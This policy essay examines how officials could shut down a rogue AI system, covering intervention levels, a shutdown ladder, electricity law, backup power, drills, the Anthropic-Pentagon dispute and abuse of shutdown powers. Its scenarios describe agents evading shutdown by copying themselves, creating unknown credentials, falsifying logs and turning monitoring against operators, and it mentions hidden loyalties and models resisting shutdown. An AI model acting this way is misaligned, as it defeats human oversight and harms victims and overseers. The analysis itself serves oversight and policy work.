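A running model needs chips, electricity, network connections and software, and somebody can interrupt it at any of these points, which Feldgoise and colleagues call intervention levels. Each level has at least one owner who can carry out a shutdown order, and interrupting the model at each level causes a different kind of collateral damage.

The developer, or a cloud company that resells the model, controls a customer's account or a hosted model. An internet provider can block one address or cut the connections between many. One address may serve a whole office, so blocking it can disconnect people who have nothing to do with the incident. The chips and the data center often belong to a cloud company or a landlord, who may know little about what the tenants are running. Cutting off a whole building stops every tenant's systems.

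The right level also depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the developer can restrict access to its programming interface, or an internet provider can filter the criminal's address. Someone could also block the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. An agent that has escaped without its developer noticing is harder to stop. Feldgoise and colleagues think stopping one may take several broader interventions at once. Several owners would then have to coordinate, which may make the response slowest in the incidents that most need a fast one.

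### A ladder with six rungs

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper that Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab published on October 28, lists similar actions in order. People would start with the first and try the next if it failed.

| Rung | Action | Who can take it | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor | Developer, or the firm using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
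| 2 | Disconnect the system voluntarily, or cancel its credentials | Developer or cloud company | The system has accounts or keys that nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer doesn't control |
| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data center operator | The operator is unwilling, out of reach or compromised, and a court order takes time |
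| 5 | Force network companies to disconnect the facility | Internet carriers, exchanges and the data center's landlord | Officials have to reach every company involved, under laws that are untested or unsuitable |
| 6 | Disconnect the facility from the electricity grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the machines on, or the system is using computers outside the United States |

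Officials would consider cutting the power only if the earlier steps had failed, because it is the least precise step and costs the most. Colgan and colleagues give four reasons the earlier steps might fail. The developer might be unwilling to act, or unable to. The system might have used its operators' own monitoring against them. Or people might not agree quickly enough that they had lost control.

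These failures could easily happen together, because a capable system trying to keep itself running would have reason to cause all of them. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) notes that models have already resisted shutdown in research.

Colgan and colleagues focus their white paper mainly on cases where a moderately dangerous system is running on machines that officials can identify and the developer can't shut it down. They don't claim that a power cut would help in every emergency. If an agent can move to other computers faster than people can detect it and issue an order, cutting the power is unlikely to work. In a crisis that threatened civilization, officials might ignore the legal obstacles.

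### The law on cutting power

Even in those cases, Colgan and colleagues conclude that no federal or state official could lawfully cut the power fast enough. They identify five ways an order to do so could fail, including difficulty finding the machines, several legal and institutional uncertainties, and backup power on the site.

The machines running an AI model may be harder to find than the site where the developer trained it. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the possible sites are smaller, less conspicuous and more numerous.

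Officials who know where an AI system is running still need legal authority to cut its power. According to Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026), grid rules don't provide for suddenly disconnecting an industrial site in this kind of emergency, and they were not written for buildings whose computers could harm people thousands of miles away. A utility can generally disconnect a customer who doesn't pay or whose equipment endangers the grid, but a data center running a rogue agent may have paid its bills and have safe wiring.

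Colgan and colleagues consider a court order the realistic way to shut down an agent if the companies won't act voluntarily. But the agent could copy itself elsewhere while the case is still being argued.

The government might also want a system to keep running. Scientific American describes a lawsuit by the NAACP, a civil rights organization, over the power source for Colossus 2, a data center belonging to Elon Musk's company xAI. The Justice Department sided with xAI, arguing that shutting off the power source would threaten national security. A senior Pentagon official told the court that xAI's Grok was one of only four proprietary frontier models able to support national security work. The case was about ordinary electricity supply, not a rogue system, and officials might argue differently in an emergency. But if one department asked a judge to order a shutdown, another could object that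 it needs the model.

Federal officials have one fast way to get data centers off the grid. On May 18, 2026, the Energy Secretary authorized PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, to direct data centers to use their backup generators as a last resort, according to Gibson Dunn's *DOE’s Emergency Order Signals New Role for Data Centers’ Backup Power* (2026). Spotlight PA (2026) reports that by July the Energy Department had given PJM this kind of authorization six times and issued a similar one for a grid operator whose territory stretches from Montana to Louisiana.

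These orders weaken the claim that officials can't act quickly, but they don't help much with a rogue AI. They are meant to prevent blackouts by moving data centers onto their own generators, so the computers stay on. An official could try to stretch the same authority to an AI emergency, much as Lutnick stretched export law in June, but would also have to keep the generators from powering the computers.

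### Backup power

Owners design data centers to switch to backup power automatically when they lose grid power. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which on-site power kept data centers running after they lost their grid connection. Northern Virginia, which has an unusually large number of data centers, has had several such events.

In July 2024, lightning there caused a transmission line fault that lasted less than a tenth of a second. Protective equipment at dozens of data centers treated the dip in voltage as an outage, and the grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand, according to the National Laboratory of the Rockies, a US government laboratory. It lost a similar amount in February 2025.

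The largest event came on July 22, 2026. By PJM's account, a mechanical failure took a single high-voltage line out of service at 7:56 a.m. Data centers using 2,970 megawatts disconnected themselves and switched to backup power. This raised the grid's voltage, and a second group using 1,099 megawatts disconnected too. PJM's total load fell by about 3,800 megawatts, or nearly 4 percent. Operators needed nine minutes to bring supply and demand back within the required limits.

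Nobody was trying to stop a computer in these cases, but they are good evidence that the servers would probably keep running if a utility cut the line on purpose. Officials would also have to warn the grid operator before disconnecting several large sites at once, because the sudden drop in demand can damage equipment.

Officials could then wait for the generators to run out of fuel, but that might take days. Gottlieb's *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES* cites Virginia's environmental agency on a fire that knocked out a substation in Loudoun County in the summer of 2025. The data centers that the substation served used backup power for several days.

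Someone could turn off the generators by hand, but this would normally be the data center's operator. An operator willing to do that could turn off the servers instead, without the utility's help. If the operator refuses, cutting the grid connection mostly means waiting for the generators to run out of fuel. Police with a court order could enter the building, but they could do that without cutting the line. Colgan and colleagues call disconnection from the grid "at best a weak backstop", which seems right.

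They also complain that current policy proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would carry out the decision. The complaint is largely fair to the American bills. H.R. 9917 requires large developers to have a working off switch, but that covers mainly the third rung, and the bill doesn't require them to test it. It is less fair to Sobel's British amendment, which would have made data center operators install shutdown equipment and rehearse using it.

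### Recognizing an emergency

People also have to agree that there is an emergency before an emergency response can start. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a 2025 RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues, found no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger that response. Developers' safety frameworks had no consistent approach to escalating a risk. Governments and companies also disagreed about which abilities could lead to a loss of control and which warning signs were best.

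Detection depended mostly on developers' own tests before release and monitoring afterwards, with few independent checks. Models may also behave differently in tests than in ordinary use. Somani and colleagues think conventional security tools, such as firewalls and malware detection, are essential but may not be enough. If a system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices, containment may fail even with good preparation.

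A year later, events supported much of this. OpenAI's staff saw an alert in June and let the test continue. Anthropic's models had broken into three outside companies since April, but Anthropic discovered this only when it reviewed its tests after OpenAI's disclosure, according to an article republished by the Office of Rep. Lieu. Anthropic could not have ordered a halt to these intrusions before it knew about them.

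Monitoring by other AI systems may shorten the delay, but it has been unreliable. Scribner reports that Anthropic tested the monitoring it used for Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, on 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring missed half of the attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight in all ten. The research nonprofit METR then spent three weeks attacking the system and found several more weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has patched.

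Somani and colleagues recommend that developers write down when and how to escalate a problem, and practice regularly. They want governments to consider mandatory incident reports and whistleblower protections, and to share information about where computing power is located. These measures would be useful even if governments never got a new shutdown power, since companies need them to use their own off switches. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, told Hall that companies without the right policies "have no prayer in a kill switch system".

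How much this matters depends on the system. Suppose an AI agent is breaking into hospitals' computers, and the Secretary of Homeland Security orders it stopped within an hour. The order also requires whoever stops it to keep the model's weights and confirm that the agent is off.

### A hosted model

In the simplest case, the agent uses a model that runs on the model developer's own servers. The developer can close the account the agent uses or withdraw the model from everyone. If a cloud company also sells access to the model, the developer may need that company's help.

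A developer that has practiced could probably carry out a shutdown order within an hour. In June, Anthropic took two models offline less than five hours after receiving Lutnick's letter, and it presumably spent some of that time deciding how to comply. Closing one account should be quicker than withdrawing a model, and the hospitals that use the model directly could keep using it.

The government may still order more than it needs to. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that officials had only blunt tools in June, including emergency export controls and private pressure. Rasser wants Congress to create an AI security review agency with purpose-built emergency powers, so that the government can match its response to the danger.

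A developer could refuse the order, and the Secretary would then need a court to enforce it. The order is more likely to fail because it comes too late, since the agent may have been in the hospitals' computer systems for a week by nine on Monday.

Stopping the model also doesn't repair what the agent has done. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI Kill Switches Won't Solve the Rogue AI Problem* (2026) points out that OpenAI still had to cancel credentials and rebuild compromised infrastructure after the Hugging Face attack. The hospitals would likewise have to find any stolen passwords and any programs the agent had left behind, since an ordinary program on a hospital's server can keep running after the model that wrote it is off. The order would prevent the agent from making new decisions, which is a large benefit, but the hospitals' security staff might still have weeks of work left.

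### A licensed model on rented hardware

Colgan and colleagues describe a harder case. A developer licenses its private weights to a mid-sized firm, which adapts the model for commercial hacking work. The firm runs the resulting agent on machines in a colocation data center, where many companies rent space and power. Over several weeks, the agent gets into a few hundred organizations, including hospitals and utilities, and starts extracting payments that look like consulting fees. It also creates new credentials for itself, so nobody has a complete list of what it can reach.

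The developer can't carry out a shutdown order from the Secretary. Its license limits what it may build and sell, but gives it no control over the finished agent or the machines it runs on.

The firm could probably stop the agent in minutes if its staff believed the order. In this scenario, though, the agent has falsified the firm's logs, so the staff see nothing wrong. They might reasonably suspect that the order was mistaken or even forged, and ask for evidence.

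The data center's operator can disconnect the firm's machines without understanding the model, but it needs to know which machines they are, and it will worry about being sued by a paying customer. If officials can show it a clear legal order, the shutdown might take an hour or two. If they can't, they have to go to court, which could take days. H.R. 9917 would probably not help, because it would cover neither the firm, which earns too little from AI, nor the operator, which supplies only space and power.

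Officials could meanwhile try to cut the building's network connections. They would have to contact every carrier that serves it, and a single missed connection could keep the agent online. Other tenants would lose their service too. If officials cut the grid power, the building's backup generators would start.

A technical change could give the developer some control. The Center for Data Innovation mentions systems that need periodic authorization to keep running. Mark Nitzberg, the Berkeley researcher, suggested to Hall that chips could stop working if an expected message from the authorities doesn't arrive each minute. According to Scribner, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed chips in 2024 that need a valid operating license. Versions of this technology exist, but the think tank says companies would have to strengthen them against determined attempts to bypass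 them.

If the check were only in the software, the firm's engineers or an intruder might be able to remove it, so a check in the chip would be stronger. But the system that sends the messages would have to be extremely reliable, because a fault in it could stop every hospital that uses those chips, and an attacker could cause such a fault.

A better law would make the most difference in this case, because the machines are in the United States and several people can turn them off. The data center's operator needs a clear duty to act and protection from lawsuits if it does, which would help more than a new power over utilities.

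### An open-weight copy abroad

In the third case, a criminal group has downloaded an open-weight model and is running it on rented servers in another country. The Secretary has nobody to send the order to. The developer can't recall the weights, and may not know that the group has them.

Only the group itself, the company that rents out the servers and the government of that country can act. A cooperative company might close the account within hours of a request from Washington, but formal requests for legal help between governments often take months. If the government there doesn't want to help, the copy may never stop.

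Some governments have prepared for AI emergencies at home. China's national cybersecurity standards committee issued a guide in September 2025 on responding to emergencies at generative AI services, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). If the copy were running in a Chinese data center, officials might have a procedure to follow, but they would still have to decide whether to use it in response to an attack on American hospitals. Chips that both countries could monitor might make a shutdown request easier to check, but no such system is in place.

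American officials could ask internet providers to block the addresses the attacks come from. That could work until the group rented other servers. For the worst cases, Michael Vermeer of RAND has explored the far more speculative option of sending other AI agents to find and disrupt a rogue system. This could mean attacking computers in a foreign country without its consent.

Even a successful shutdown request would stop only one copy of the system. Anyone who kept the model file could start another the same afternoon on different machines. The British government made a similar argument when it rejected an off switch, a decision Hale (2026) describes in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*.

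That leaves the hospitals to defend themselves. Gruetzemacher separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. When it would be impossible, the priority is to invest early in resilience and leave an AI system fewer ways to attack. The hospitals would need to have patched their software and made offline copies of their records before Monday morning.

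### Drills and an inventory

Timed drills could settle much of the disagreement about the first two cases. A useful drill would begin with an order the staff did not expect and end when an inspector confirmed that the system was off. It would record how long each person took to answer the order, verify it and act on it. A developer could practice on a test copy of its model without disrupting service to customers.

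RAND already runs exercises called Day After AGI, in which participants simulate a meeting of the president's senior national security officials during an AI crisis and recommend a response. The exercises are valuable practice in making the decision, but they can't show whether staff at a data center in Virginia would answer the phone when officials called.

The results could change what Congress should do. If a firm and its landlord could reliably stop a licensed model within an hour, it would hardly matter that officials can't lawfully cut the electricity. If stopping it took three days, the case for giving officials direct authority over data center operators would be much stronger.

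Officials also need a list of where models run. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests using a data center's computing capacity to decide whether it needs oversight. That makes sense for training, but a threshold high enough to be practical could miss many of the smaller sites that can run a finished model. For licensed models, developers could instead record every firm that holds their weights, the building where it runs them, and a contact there who can be reached at night. Developers would have to guard these records because they would be useful to thieves. The records also wouldn't cover open-weight copies, because nobody knows how many exist or where they are.

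An ordinary drill would still be too easy, because the staff would have accurate logs and a system that wasn't working against them. Testers could make it harder by showing the staff false readings, or by giving the test agent an account that isn't in the inventory.

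## Whether the power to shut down AI would be abused

Drills and inventories would make shutdown orders more reliable, but they would also make the off switch more useful to someone who wants to misuse it. A government could shut down the models of a company it dislikes and spare those of a company it favors. A company could threaten to turn off a system that the army depends on. A country that hosts the leading models could cut off its allies' access to them. Anthropic was involved in disputes about all three in 2026.

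### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American intelligence and defense agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military users always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons fire without human involvement. At first the Pentagon did not treat these terms as a security problem. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

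That fall, the Pentagon asked for a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law wasn't written for the amount of surveillance AI makes possible.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he would label it a "supply-chain risk" or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. It is hard to justify both threats, because the label would mean that Claude was too dangerous to buy, while using the Act would mean that the military couldn't do without it.

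Anthropic refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, more than an hour before Hegseth's deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and called the company a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". Hegseth then ordered the label and told military contractors to end all business with Anthropic, including work unrelated to the military. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed the order to contractors.

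In procurement law, a supply-chain risk is broadly the danger that someone will tamper with a product the government buys, for example by hiding spyware in it. Congress was thinking of Russian and Chinese suppliers when it passed the latest version of the law in 2018. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) says that, as far as the company knows, the government had never used that version to label a supplier a risk before.

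### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth based the label on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

| | District court, San Francisco | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | An older military procurement law | The 2018 supply-chain law |
| Risk it covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or "subvert" a system | "Any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function |
| Ruling | August 27, for Anthropic | September 25, for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
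| Why the Pentagon acted, according to the court | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic refused an essential contract term |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin also blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported the next day that the government was expected to appeal.

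In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that Anthropic meant well but held that its motives didn't matter under the 2018 law. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law covered deception and sabotage, not a supplier openly enforcing its own terms. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would also have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk the label.

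The courts also disagree about why the Pentagon acted, and the difference between the two laws can't explain this disagreement. Lin relied partly on timing. The only document giving the government's reasons was a four-page memo that Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating the contract, wrote one business day after Hegseth announced the decision. The department's rules assign that assessment to an intelligence official. On March 4, the day Anthropic received the formal notice, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract: "I think we are very close here."

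The appeals court gave a simpler explanation, that the Pentagon wanted a contract term, Anthropic wouldn't accept it, and the Pentagon stopped buying. That could explain why Anthropic lost its military work, but not why the housing finance agency had to stop using Claude or why Hegseth told contractors to drop Anthropic even for civilian work. Those measures look much more like punishment.

These rulings matter for an off switch because H.R. 9917 would send appeals to the same court in Washington. In April the court refused to suspend the label while the case continued. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the needs of an active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September it excused the Pentagon for sending its supporting documents more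 than two weeks after the label took effect. Anthropic had since had its chance to object, and had failed. Neither decision gives a developer much reason to expect a quick suspension of a shutdown order.

The full court could still change this. On October 13, Anthropic asked it to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse expects the judges to agree, because they have reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

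### Was the June order selective?

The Commerce Department's letter in June targeted Anthropic, which the administration was already fighting in court. Hegseth celebrated by defending the Pentagon's decision to throw the company out, writing that "every passing day proves why that was the right move". Rozenshtein quotes this and notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities.

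Hegseth's remark is weak evidence about the letter, though, because he was defending his own decision from months earlier and the letter came from a different department. The remark shows that he was pleased, but not that he or his dispute caused the letter.

The government's stated reason was that Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards and Anthropic would not withdraw the model. The timing offers some support for this, since relations had been improving before the letter, which makes revenge a less likely motive. White House officials had discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos in April, and Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026) reports that the dispute had shown signs of easing in parts of the government. Officials also lifted the controls within three weeks.

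But the same reason should have applied to other developers. In Anthropic's comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found the same flaws, but OpenAI received no letter. When officials worried about OpenAI's next model, they asked for a staged release and got one.

There are innocent explanations for the difference. Amazon had reported on Fable but not on GPT-5.5, and officials may have believed the bypass exposed abilities only Mythos had. OpenAI also did what officials asked.

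That last point suggests another explanation, which Elly Rostoum puts forward in an opinion piece for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA). In Rostoum's view, the administration increases the pressure each time Anthropic declines a request. In both February and June, officials made a demand with a short deadline, the company refused, and officials turned to a national security law. On this account, they might have done the same to any developer that refused, whatever its politics.

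Two cases are weak evidence of a pattern, and no other leading developer has publicly refused such a demand, so there is nothing to compare them with. Still, punishment for refusal fits the facts better than political revenge does. There is fairly strong evidence that Anthropic was treated unequally in June, but only weak evidence of a political motive. Punishing refusal would be bad even without a political motive, because it would make every "voluntary" request compulsory.

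A new shutdown power could make selective enforcement easier. H.R. 9917 defines loss of control so broadly that every large developer would probably have incidents that qualify. Officials could then choose which developers' incidents to act on, and each order might be lawful if a court reviewed it in isolation. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* reports critics' worry that the power could become a political weapon.

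### Protecting a favored company

Officials can also favor a company by not ordering it to shut down its AI. This is harder to prove, because without an order there is no document and nobody to sue over it.

There is little evidence so far on whether the power to shut down AI would be abused. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, and Amodei told staff in a leaked memo that Anthropic was out of favor partly for not supporting Trump. The Justice Department defended xAI's power supply in court on national security grounds. Each of these has an ordinary explanation, since the Pentagon would need another supplier after dropping Anthropic, and the military did use xAI's model.

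Officials might hesitate to shut down a system they rely on. If a government department depends on one company's model, its officials have a motive to doubt evidence that the model is dangerous, even if they have no political friends at the company. A rule requiring the Secretary to explain in writing any decision not to act on a verifier's warning would at least create a record.

### A company's hold over the government

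The Pentagon mainly argued that the danger came from a company having power over the state, rather than the reverse. Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations".

Part of the worry came from a single conversation, in which an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Press reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president in January. Michael took the question as a sign that the company might make its software stop working. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

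Anthropic replied that it couldn't do what Michael feared. The company says that once Claude is on a classified network, Anthropic can't see how anyone uses the model, change it or turn it off. The model doesn't update itself like a phone app. Anthropic has to supply a new one, which the Pentagon tests before use. The company also argued that a saboteur would have accepted the contract quietly and caused trouble later.

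Lin found that the government had not rebutted the evidence about access. In a sworn statement on March 17, Michael said it was reasonably likely that Anthropic would alter or "even shut off" the military's use of Claude. A second statement a week later omitted the claim and covered only new versions. The government's lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access was not the department's "true concern".

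The appeals judges thought the concern about new versions of Claude was enough to uphold the Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic. At the hearing in May, Judge Katsas asked the lawyers to set aside the real-time kill switch and consider the models the military would need three months later, which would be "totally different" from the current ones, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Anthropic decides in training what each new model will refuse to do, so a future version could refuse a task during a battle without anyone at Anthropic intervening. The opinion noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once blocked tasks that government users wanted done, according to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026). Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label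 Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) quotes Katsas as writing that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might redesign Claude to prevent such work.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, makes a broader version of the argument. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he accepts that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business, but objects to a supplier of critical systems keeping control over their lawful military uses.

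Anthropic seems to be right that it has no off switch for Claude on classified networks, and the Pentagon is right that it depends on Anthropic's choices if it wants newer versions. How much this dependence matters is determined by how easily the Pentagon can switch suppliers. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors. But he allowed up to six months to remove Claude, and by spring the government was discussing how to use Mythos. Replacing a supplier is evidently possible but slow, and officials don't like giving up the best model.

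A company has far more power over customers who use a hosted model. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. The refusals were accidental, and the agency had no complaint on record about how Anthropic handled them. A deliberate refusal can matter more. In September 2022, during the war between Russia and Ukraine, Elon Musk turned down a Ukrainian request to switch on Starlink, his private company's satellite internet service, near Crimea for an attack on Russian ships.

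An off switch law could accidentally increase this power. If H.R. 9917's rules applied to copies on classified networks, Anthropic might have to build the remote control it told two courts it doesn't have. That would also defeat the purpose of the White House memorandum from early June, which was meant to rule out such control. Congress could avoid the conflict by making the military responsible for stopping its own copies.

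### A host country's hold over its allies

Foreign governments have no vote in Congress and no contract with the Commerce Department. According to Rostoum, Britain had reviewed Fable 5 before its release, but British users lost access to it along with everybody else. She writes that the cut-off angered Europeans and showed that access to AI is "a foreign policy lever" that Washington can pull alone. Retailleau expressed the same fear in the remark about a country being unplugged overnight.

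The June letter shows that the United States can cut off its allies, but it is much weaker evidence that the United States would do so to get something from them. Lutnick said he feared Chinese and Russian military intelligence, and the government made no demand of France or Britain. Less reassuringly, American companies and agencies on Lutnick's list got Mythos back first, and Anthropic's foreign partners were still waiting when Fable returned to the public.

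Satellite imagery offers a closer example of deliberate pressure. In March 2025, during a dispute with Ukraine over peace talks, the United States suspended Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images supplied through a US government program. It restored access within days, after Ukraine agreed to support a ceasefire. An administration willing to cut off a country at war could presumably cut off access to an AI model during a trade dispute.

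How much an ally would give up to keep a model depends on how good the best alternative is. Rostoum expects Chinese models to match Fable within months. If so, a French company could switch, though moving a hospital's or bank's systems to another model takes time, and the French government may not want hospitals and banks to depend on China. Each time the United States uses this power, it also gives customers a reason to leave American developers. Rubio's instruction to diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" suggests that the US government understands this risk. Europe also has leverage, because the world's most advanced chips are made with machines from ASML, a Dutch company.

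H.R. 9917 would make foreign users' dependence on American decisions more explicit. Under the bill, an American secretary could stop a model for users everywhere after consulting only other American officials, and a hospital in Lyon that used the model would have no right to appeal.

### AI-enabled coups

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) describe a more extreme abuse in *AI-Enabled Coups*, published by the research institute Forethought. Anyone who seizes power over a country has so far needed a lot of help. Soldiers have to obey and officials have to keep the ministries running, and coups have failed because enough of them refused. If AI systems could do this work, a small group might no longer need many people's consent. Davidson and colleagues are worried about three things in particular:

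- Leaders could deploy AI systems that are loyal to them personally and would follow illegal orders.
- Someone could hide a loyalty in a model during training. If that model then helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on.
- A few people could have exclusive access to the strongest abilities in hacking, weapons design or strategy.

The group might be an AI company's executives, a president, or generals. Whether an off switch would help depends on who holds it.

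| Who is trying to seize power | If the government holds the switch | If only the company holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Company executives | Officials could stop the company's models, if they find out in time and can reach the machines | The executives would leave their own models running |
| A president and close allies | They could stop other people's models and leave their own running | The company could withdraw hosted models, but not copies on military networks |

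Neither arrangement protects against abuse by the people who control it. Shutting down every model in the country would hurt the people who ordered it as well as their opponents. A selective shutdown is more dangerous because it would create the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues warn about. For example, a president could claim during a disputed election that several commercial models are out of control and order them offline. Journalists, courts and state governments would lose tools they rely on, while the president's own agencies kept theirs. H.R. 9917 would make this too easy, because it sets no time limit on an order and the president can dismiss every official involved.

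The bill might also miss hidden loyalties. A model concealing its intentions from a monitor would count as a covered incident. But auditors testing the model are the people most likely to find a hidden loyalty, and the bill excludes what happens in structured testing.

Anthropic's two contract terms, on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, could help prevent a coup. Both technologies could replace people whose refusal might stop one, so a supplier that won't provide AI for those purposes keeps one such refusal in place. On the other hand, the appeals court wrote that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks, and voters can remove a president but not Amodei. This objection is persuasive as long as the president obeys the law, but a coup puts that in doubt. That doesn't mean companies should have the final say, because their executives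 are also among the possible plotters.

The argument about coups is mostly about how one could happen. Nobody has yet used AI to take over a country, and no army can replace most of its soldiers and officers with AI today. Competition also reduces the risk, since exclusive access is hard to keep while several companies have models of similar strength. The risk of a coup is therefore a poor reason to reject every emergency power now, but a better reason to avoid giving one official an open-ended power, because a law that Congress passes in 2027 could still be in force when AI can do much more of the work of soldiers and officers.

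### Abuse, or no off switch

The risk of abuse exists even without a new shutdown law. In less than four months, from February to June, officials threatened Anthropic with a wartime production law, labeled it under two procurement laws and restricted its models under an export law, none of which was written for shutting down AI. A new law would reduce the danger only if it replaced some of these powers or proved harder to misuse. H.R. 9917 leaves them all in place and adds another that can be used under loose conditions.

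There is also limited evidence that the government needs the power to force a shutdown. In the incidents that companies disclosed in 2026, the usual problem was that nobody had noticed or understood what the agents were doing. No leading developer is publicly known to have refused to stop a system that it knew was causing serious harm. Anthropic did decline to withdraw Fable, but the harm at stake appears to have been small.

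So far, there is more evidence of misuse than of need. That record may be a poor guide, because models are becoming more capable and a single disaster could outweigh all the misuse so far. People who want an off switch often argue that a mistaken shutdown is temporary, while a catastrophe is permanent. This is a good argument for an order lasting a few days, but a weaker one for an order that officials can extend indefinitely, because a seizure of power might also be permanent. An open-ended power held by one secretary therefore seems worse than the present muddle, while a power to issue short orders that an outside judge must confirm seems better.

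Several developments could change this assessment. If the full appeals court adopted Henderson's view, companies would have more protection against the next label, and there would be more reason to trust the same court with shutdown orders. Anthropic's lawsuits over the Pentagon label revealed Michael's memo and emails, and similar documents from Commerce about the June letter might show whether officials considered restricting other models before they chose Anthropic's. An order based on similar evidence against a company on good terms with the administration would weaken the charge of favoritism.

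The case for letting governments shut down AI would be much stronger if a developer knowingly kept a dangerous system running, or if people died while officials searched for a law they could use. It would be weaker if Washington cut off an ally's access during a trade dispute. If auditors found a hidden loyalty in a model that a government was already using, it would matter a great deal whether anyone outside that government could turn the model off.

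## How governments took over wireless, telephones, atomic energy and steel

The US government has been using its power over AI companies for less than a year. Its dealings with older technologies are easier to judge because most of them are over. Between 1917 and 1952, it took control of wireless stations, the telephone and telegraph network, atomic energy and most of the steel industry. Each is usually counted as a seizure, in which a state takes ownership or operating control of private property or a private industry. After the First World War, officials wanted to keep the wireless stations and the telephones, but Congress refused. Congress chose state ownership for atomic energy. The steel seizure lasted less than eight weeks before the Supreme Court ended it.

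### Wireless, 1914 to 1920

The Navy shut down a wireless station more than two years before the United States entered World War I. In August 1914, President Woodrow Wilson barred stations on American soil from helping either side, and the Navy put censors in some of them. American Marconi, the largest wireless company, denied that the Navy had any right to censor it. On September 2, its station at Siasconset, Massachusetts, passed on a British cruiser's request for supplies without showing it to the censor. The Navy asked for an explanation, didn't get one it accepted, and closed the station on September 24.

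The Navy kept the station closed for 114 days, until January 16, 1915, according to Howeth's *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (1963). That is six times as long as Fable 5 was offline in 2026. American Marconi had asked a federal court to stop the Navy from interfering, but the court dismissed the suit for lack of jurisdiction and the company did not appeal, so no court decided whether the Navy had the authority to close the station. Howeth was a Navy captain and tells the story from the Navy's side.

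The full takeover came on April 6, 1917, the day the United States declared war on Germany. Wilson relied on the Radio Act of 1912, which let the president close stations or take control of them in wartime. His order called for the government to operate the stations it needed and close the rest (U.S. State Department, *Executive Order No. 2585*, 1917). The Navy took over 59 commercial stations, according to a note in its published documents. Amateurs had to lower their antennas and seal their equipment (Janson and Yoo, *The Wires Go to War*, 2013).

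Government control helped the technology in one way. Several companies held patents on parts of the vacuum tube, and each could stop the others from making a good one. The Navy promised to protect manufacturers from patent lawsuits, so they could combine the best designs. But the Navy could have done this without running any stations. Meanwhile, the ban on amateurs stopped thousands of people from experimenting.

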